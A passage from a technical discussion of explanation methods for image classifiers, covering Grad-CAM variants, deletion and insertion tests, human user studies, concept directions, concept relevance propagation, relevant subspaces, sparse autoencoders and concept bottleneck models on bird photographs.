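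The hand-sign results suggest that both accounts are partly right. Random deletion gave nearly the same area for hands and leaves (0.211 and 0.225), but deletion by Grad-CAM gave 0.081 for hands and 0.356 for leaves. Compact holes therefore harmed hand-sign classification much more than leaf classification. We would expect this if the evidence is in a hand that fills only part of the frame, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

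A better control for the leaves would delete pixels in the order of another leaf's map. The holes would then have a similar shape, and only their location would differ. If the correct map still did no better, that would be good evidence that the location hardly matters.

### Hand signs, where the tighter maps scored worse

The Grad-CAM++ maps of hand signs fit closely around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Grad-CAM did better on both tests, although a viewer might well prefer the tighter maps. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, including parts that the tighter maps leave out.

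They also report the average drop, which is the percentage of confidence the network loses when the photograph is multiplied by the map, turning the photograph black where the map is dark. It was 53.7 per cent for Grad-CAM and 97.4 per cent for Grad-CAM++. This is weaker support for their conclusion than it seems, because any broad map has a low average drop. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with "Fake-CAM", a map that is uniformly bright except for one dark pixel in the corner. Its average drop on VGG-16 was 0.15 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for Grad-CAM.

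Squaring every value in a map also makes it tighter, which increases the contrast and usually increases the average drop. But the order of the pixels stays the same, so the deletion and insertion areas don't change. Grad-CAM's advantage on those two tests must therefore come from ranking the pixels differently. The deletion result is the better evidence, since insertion tends to give better scores to spread-out maps anyway.

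It still doesn't show that the tightness was the problem. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, which can change the ranking for reasons unrelated to how widely the evidence is spread. Poppi and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM++ gave broader maps than Grad-CAM in all six networks they tested and did better on deletion, insertion and average drop in every one.

Five of those six networks normally have a pooled linear head, for which Grad-CAM divides the score exactly among the positions of the last layer. Evidently, an exact division doesn't necessarily produce the best deletion order. When evidence is redundant, the amount a region contributed to the score differs from the amount the score would drop if that region were removed. Positions in the last layer also correspond only roughly to pixels.

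### What a broad map can mean

A Grad-CAM map may be broad because the evidence is spread across the image or because the map's grid is coarse. In the hand-sign network, the grid had 14 by 14 positions, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, and enlarging it blurs the boundaries further. Ahmed and Syfullah note that the maps can't resolve the edges of individual fingers. The network most often confuses two signs whose difference is finer than the grid.

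Averaging the gradient can also broaden a map. The network's head uses both the average and the maximum of each channel. If a channel has activations (4, 3, 3, 3) and its maximum has a weight of 1, the maximum contributes 4 to the score, and the gradient of that contribution is (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying this gradient by the activations at each position gives (4, 0, 0, 0), while Grad-CAM first averages the gradient to 0.25 and gives (1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75).

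The narrow map correctly shows where the maximum was. But if we set that position to zero, the score falls only to 3, because another position then has the maximum. Grad-CAM happens to show these substitute positions, but it would produce the same map if the head used only the first position, so we can't tell from the map whether the head uses the others.

One check is to delete places together as well as separately. For two patches, we can compare the score with both, with each alone, and with neither:

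$$I = S_{12} - S_1 - S_2 + S_0$$

In the earlier table, $I$ is −1 when either patch is enough, 0 when each supplies half, and 1 when both are necessary. Integrated gradients and Shapley values miss this distinction. A 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of positions and far too many larger groups to test them all, so dividing the marked region into a few large pieces is more practical.

We can also keep one piece of the image and remove everything else. If several separate pieces of a leaf each preserve the classifier's answer, the evidence is repeated. If only the centre of the bright region does, the rest of the highlight may come from the coarse grid or from averaging the gradient. Computing HiResCAM at the same layer helps separate these two causes, because it uses the same grid but doesn't average the gradient. A smaller highlight would point to averaging, but if the classifier's head takes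 a maximum, it could also mean that the map omits other pieces that could have supported the same answer.

Both checks create unnatural images. Training a new network on images without the marked region, as with the masked brain scans, mostly avoids this problem. If accuracy hardly changes, the remaining parts contain enough information to classify the image. The original network could have used them, but this result doesn't show that it did. The shape of the hole can also reveal the class, since a hole that follows the outline of the fingers would show the sign even with every pixel of the hand removed.

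### Training a network to produce tighter maps

Some researchers change the network so that its maps look better. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested one such method on 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour. The method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, penalises the network during training if cropping or flipping a scan does not change its Grad-CAM map in the same way, or if the map is too similar to those of other scans. Training does not use tumour outlines.

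The maps moved towards the tumours. The brightest pixel fell inside the tumour's outline in 36.0 per cent of scans, up from 27.2 per cent, and the share of brightness inside the outline rose from 11.2 to 18.0 per cent. The deletion area got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41, while the insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78. A third test, which removes whole regions in order, gave 0.57 for both networks. The changes in deletion and insertion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, and the study used one dataset and one random seed. Akter and colleagues conclude that better agreement with the tumour is not evidence that a map is more faithful.

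The comparison is also difficult because training changed the network as well as the map. In the four-patch image, a perfect map scores 0.375 on deletion and 0.875 on insertion if either patch is enough, but 0.125 and 0.625 if both are necessary. A network that relies on more redundant evidence therefore has higher areas on both tests, even if its maps are equally faithful. Both areas rose by 0.05 in the tumour study, so the penalty may have made the network less sensitive to missing pixels without making its maps better or worse. Repeating the tests with pixels in random order on each network would help show whether it did.

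*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* proposes training a network directly on deletion and insertion scores. The same concern applies here, because an improved score could come from a change in how the network responds to altered images.

Concentrating the map on the tumour could make it less faithful. Earlier work on this dataset found that tumour type can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, partly because of how the slices were selected. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94 per cent accurate, yet less than 6 per cent of the maps' brightness lay inside the tumour. If the networks used evidence outside the tumour, a faithful map would have to mark it.

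## Taxi photographs with captions, and maps drawn for one concept at a time

A saliency map highlights regions of an image, but viewers must judge what the network found there and how much it affected the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people can do this. They added captions to the bottom of photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the dataset whose captions differed in reliability. In the most reliable version, every captioned taxi photograph had the word "cab". In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct one with a fixed probability.

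To learn what each network relied on, Kim and colleagues tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the picture. All four networks relied more on the picture for taxis, while for cucumbers some relied on the picture and some on the caption. They call these results an approximate ground truth. However, a network that can use either source also keeps its accuracy when the caption is missing, even if the caption had been adding to its score.

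Fifty online workers then looked at maps from two of the networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and one with random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on 10-point scales. Workers correctly identified which mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

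Successes and failures may have balanced out to give an average near 50 per cent, because whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not. The average therefore doesn't mean that every map looked ambiguous. The caption also had its own area of the image, so it was clear what a highlight there referred to. Viewers probably had trouble comparing amounts, because a heatmap doesn't display totals and they had to weigh a few bright letters against a whole taxi.

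### Later user studies

The 2017 caption experiment didn't include Grad-CAM. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test that included it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Groups of 25 online workers then judged whether the border had influenced the network, with each group seeing one kind of explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five methods.

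| Explanation | Border mattered | Border didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1 | 72.6 |

People shown integrated gradients again performed close to chance, and they reported the highest confidence. Grad-CAM helped people notice the border when it mattered, but when the border had no effect, they still blamed it nearly half the time. People did best with concept relevance propagation, which draws a separate map for each channel, although they rated it the least clear.

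That group also saw example images showing what each channel responds to, so we can't tell how much the separate maps contributed. *FaCT* (2025) used a survey that could separate the effect of the maps from that of the example images. Participants saw the images that most strongly activate a concept, sometimes with the relevant pixels highlighted and sometimes without, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept.

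A map can also make people worse at predicting a classifier's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which people saw five examples and then predicted a classifier's answers on seven new images. A control group received maps of visually conspicuous places, which contained no information about the classifier, and predicted less accurately than people who had no explanation. Maps may be more useful alongside named concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could inspect and correct a model's concepts were 75 per cent accurate, and those who also had saliency maps were 81.7 per cent accurate. The evidence that the maps helped is suggestive at most (one-tailed p = 0.09).

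### Finding a concept's direction and testing it

Kim and colleagues proposed measuring a network's response to a concept directly. To study stripes, we collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through the network, and record the activations of one layer. We then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. In one of their tests, 30 photographs per concept were enough.

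The next step is to find out how the score for "zebra" changes when we move the activations slightly in that direction. If $h$ is the score as a function of the layer's activations $a$, and $v$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, the change is the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

Kim and colleagues compute $S$ for every photograph of a zebra and report how often it is positive. A random set of photographs would also produce a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spurious link between dots and zebras.

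In the caption experiment, the resulting scores closely followed the approximate ground truth. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the network's accuracy without captions.

The share of positive derivatives ignores their size. In a network with a pooled linear head, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same for every image, so the share computed there can only be 0 or 1. In the ear-and-grass network, both concepts would score 1, although an ear counts twice as much as grass.

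The method doesn't produce a map either. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer, so their vector has one entry for every channel at every position, and a direction learned from captions may partly encode their location at the bottom of the image. To draw a map for one concept, we need a direction over the channels alone that we can apply at any position.

### Splitting the ear-and-grass map

Suppose we know the direction $d_k$ of each concept and how strongly it is present at each position, $s_{k,p}$. The activations at position $p$ are then the sum of the directions multiplied by their strengths. If $\alpha$ holds the channel weights, the value of the class activation map is

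$$\alpha^{T}A_p = \alpha^{T}\sum_k s_{k,p}\,d_k = \sum_k s_{k,p}\,(\alpha^{T}d_k)$$

Each term in the last sum is one concept's contribution at that position. The table shows these contributions for the three codes from the earlier example, which all had the map (4, 0, 0, 1).

| Channels | Ear direction | Grass direction | Channel weights | Weight of ear | Weight of grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
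| Ear; grass | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ear + grass; ear − grass | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ear + grass; ear + 2 × grass | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

The ear has a strength of 4 at the top left, and the grass has a strength of 2 at the bottom right. The map therefore splits into (4, 0, 0, 0) for the ear and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the grass in all three codes. Mixing the channels changes the directions and the weights, but not their product.

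Here we could have guessed the split, because the two concepts are in different places. Drawing a separate map for each concept is more useful when they share a position, especially if their contributions cancel in the ordinary map, because the separate maps still show both.

The practical problem is to find the directions. The simplest approach assumes that each channel already stands for one concept.

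### One map per channel

Concept relevance propagation makes this assumption for simplicity, though Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together. The method modifies layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score for one class, say "dog", and passes relevance backward as usual until it reaches a chosen layer. There it sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the one of interest, perhaps a channel that responds to fur, and then continues to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the "dog" score through that channel, and its values add up to the channel's share of the score.

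To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it receives the most relevance. It is more common to choose the images in which the channel is most active, but a channel can be active without affecting the answer. They found four channels that responded to buttons and keys. In photographs of remote controls, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. In photographs of laptops, these effects were nearly reversed.

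The separate maps also showed that a VGG-16 network had learned to use a watermark in faint white lettering as evidence for "safe", because many training photographs of safes carried it. The map for channel 361, one of those involved, also marked the lettering in photographs of several other classes. But the same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it to fix the fault could have harmed correct predictions.

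Channel 361 therefore doesn't stand for watermarks alone, and its map has to be interpreted separately for each class. In the ear-and-grass network, the method works perfectly with the first code. But with the sum-and-difference code, keeping only the "ear + grass" channel gives (3, 0, 0, 1.5), which is a map of both concepts. To map them separately, we need to split along directions that can combine channels.

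### One map per subspace

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, do this by inserting a virtual layer into the network. It multiplies the activations at each position by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates them onto new axes, and then rotates them back, so the network's output doesn't change. They divide the new axes into groups, called subspaces, and treat each group as a concept. If $U_k$ holds the axes of group $k$, $a$ the activations and $c$ the network's response to each channel, the group's relevance is

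$$R_k = (U_k^{T}a)^{T}(U_k^{T}c)$$

For gradient times input, $c$ is the gradient. The groups' relevances add up to the layer's relevance, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. Passing each group's relevance back to the pixels gives a separate map for each group.

In the sum-and-difference code, the directions for ear and grass are at right angles, so an orthogonal matrix can separate them exactly. In the third code, they point in similar directions, (1, 1) and (1, 2), so no orthogonal matrix can align with both. If one axis follows the ear, the maps become (4, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 0, −2). The maps still add up to (4, 0, 0, 1), but the ear's map now has a bright mark on the grass. A correct total doesn't show that the split is correct. Chormai and colleagues adapt the virtual layer when they use labeled concepts whose directions aren't at right angles, but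 their own method for finding subspaces requires right angles.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis needs no labeled concepts. For each class, Chormai and colleagues picked 20 positions in each of 500 training images, which gave 10,000 sets of activations and responses. They started from a random orthogonal matrix and adjusted it so that every subspace had very high relevance in at least some images. For "basketball", the four subspaces seemed to capture the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball.

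They evaluated the split with a deletion test that removes the top patches of all four maps together. The table gives the area under the curve for two networks; lower is better.

| Split into four maps | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 |
| Subspaces found from activations alone | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| Subspaces found from activations and responses | 2.81 | 1.96 |

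For VGG-16, random subspaces gave 60 per cent of the improvement. This may be because removing the top patches of several maps together spreads the damage over more parts of the image, which matters when any one part is enough to produce the answer. For NFNet-F0, most of the improvement depended on finding suitable subspaces, but taking the network's response into account made no difference.

A watermark provided a more convincing test. VGG-16 used Chinese characters printed on photographs as evidence for "carton", and one of the four subspaces captured them. The subspace's relevance distinguished images with the characters from others with an AUROC of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering ordinary maps gave 0.842. When Chormai and colleagues added such characters to a quarter of the photographs of other classes, accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the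 subspace's relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 points. The subspace had captured something that affected the network's answers, although its relevance also included some legitimate evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

Four subspaces can't name everything in a photograph, and with superposition, a layer holds more concepts than it has channels. A sparse autoencoder looks for a much larger set of directions. It is a small network trained on another network's activations. For a vision transformer, it takes the numbers $e$ in one patch token and computes a longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the token from them:

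$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions. Plotting one feature's strength over all patches shows where it is active. To show how much it contributed to a class score, we multiply the strengths by the score's gradient along the feature's direction. The features' contributions don't add up exactly, because the constant $b_{pre}$ and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct don't belong to any feature.

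Sparseness makes an answer possible when there are more directions than channels, but it can't restore lost information. In the earlier two-channel code for dog, ball and grass, the three directions add up to zero. If all three concepts are equally strong at one position, both activations are zero, and an autoencoder would detect nothing there.

The features are also not unique. If fur and a collar always appeared in the same patches, one feature for the pair would rebuild the tokens just as accurately as two separate features, and fewer features would be active. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found autoencoder features unstable, and others suggesting that some concepts don't correspond to single directions.

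Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the usual quality measures could at least identify good features. For each feature, a language model read captions of patches from five images that strongly activated the feature, along with the feature's activations, and guessed the common concept. A language model then used this guess to predict the feature's activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. They checked the procedure with a user survey and applied it to features from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer on three image collections.

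This score didn't correlate with established measures such as reconstruction error or sparseness, and those measures didn't correlate with one another. An autoencoder that rebuilds tokens accurately from a few features may therefore have features that people can't interpret. We can still use a feature if it reappears when we retrain the autoencoder, and if removing it changes the network's answers as we would predict from its map. It then doesn't matter much that other decompositions exist.

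Even a sound feature may not give a useful map. According to *CFM* (2026), features learned from a summary of the whole image aren't localised, so *CFM* encodes each patch token separately. But patch tokens may hold information from elsewhere in the image, and this varies between networks. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) located concepts in the correct patches more reliably with DINOv2 than with CLIP. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the patches where a feature is active may not explain it, because some features respond to content outside those patches.

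### Directions depend on the examples and the method

A direction learned from examples people chose represents whatever those examples share. Kim and colleagues learned a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. Repeating the training with new random photographs wouldn't reveal this, because the suits are in the concept examples every time.

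In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem by using parts of photographs. They use a language-based procedure to generate attributes such as "floppy ears" and a segmentation program to cut them out. A concept's direction is the average activation for its segments minus the average for segments showing other concepts. They average this direction over positions, so that each channel has one weight, and use the weights to map where the concept is present. Multiplying this map by relevance from layer-wise relevance propagation gives the concept's contribution. They draw such maps only for convolutional networks, because positions in vision transformers don't correspond reliably to parts of the image.

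Even with perfect examples, the result can depend on how we calculate the direction. In the third ear-and-grass code, grass changes the activations along (1, 2). But a classifier trained to detect grass has to ignore ears, which change the activations along (1, 1), so it needs a vector at right angles to that, such as (−1, 1). Moving the activations along this vector adds grass but also removes some of the ear. The channel weights are (1.5, −0.5), so the directional derivative is negative:

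$$1.5\times(-1) + (-0.5)\times 1 = -2$$

The concept test would report that grass counts against "dog", although its true weight is 0.5.

A difference of averages has the opposite weakness. Suppose the ear segments have activations (4, 4) and the grass segments have (2, 4), as in our example, so the difference is (2, 0). Multiplying it by the activations at each position and rescaling gives a presence map for "ear" of (1, 0, 0, 0.5), which marks the grass half as strongly as the ear. After we multiply by relevance, as Elisha and colleagues do, the grass is still a quarter as bright as the ear. With the first code, the same calculation marks only the ear.

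Using two vectors for each concept fixes both errors. The classifier's vector, (−1, 1), detects how much grass is present. At the bottom right, its dot product with the activations (2, 4) gives the correct strength of 2. The direction in which grass changes the activations, (1, 2), gives its weight of 0.5. Multiplying the strength by the weight gives the correct contribution of 1. In practice, we need examples in which ears and grass vary independently, and these are hard to collect for concepts that usually appear together.

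### A concept's map on the wrong part of a bird

Labels can also cause a score named after one part of an object to depend on another part. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "curved beak" and then predict the class from them. The CUB dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and these models commonly use 112 of its concepts.

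The usual training labels are the same for every photograph of a species. If most photographs of a species show a yellow belly, they all get the yellow-belly label, even those where the belly is hidden. These labels match what people recorded for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time.

To see which pixels each concept score came from, Saralajew and colleagues trained a network that computes every score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The location of the highest-scoring patch is therefore exact and doesn't depend on a saliency method. They counted a location as correct if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the relevant body part, in images 224 pixels wide. The table gives the share of correct locations when they trained the network on species labels and on labels for individual photographs.

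| Part described by the concept | Species labels | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species labels, the network usually predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail from the head. The head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines all the labels. The network matched 90.4 per cent of the species labels, more than the 82 per cent we would expect if it reported only what each photograph showed.

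A map that marks the head for "yellow belly" is therefore faithful, and the concept's name is misleading. A blurring experiment supports this. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part a concept described, the concept's score fell by 0.755 for heads but only 0.135 for other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Individual labels reduced the bias towards the head but didn't remove it, and tails and legs remained poorly located. The test covers only concepts that the network predicted correctly and parts that were visible, so it may miss other errors. The network also learned these concepts from labels during training. Directions found after training could have the same fault if their examples come with species labels, but directions found from segments cut from photographs should be less prone to it.

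Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which passes additional information about each concept to its final classifier. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area, but blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. Even an accurate map of such a concept score would therefore miss much of the evidence for the species.
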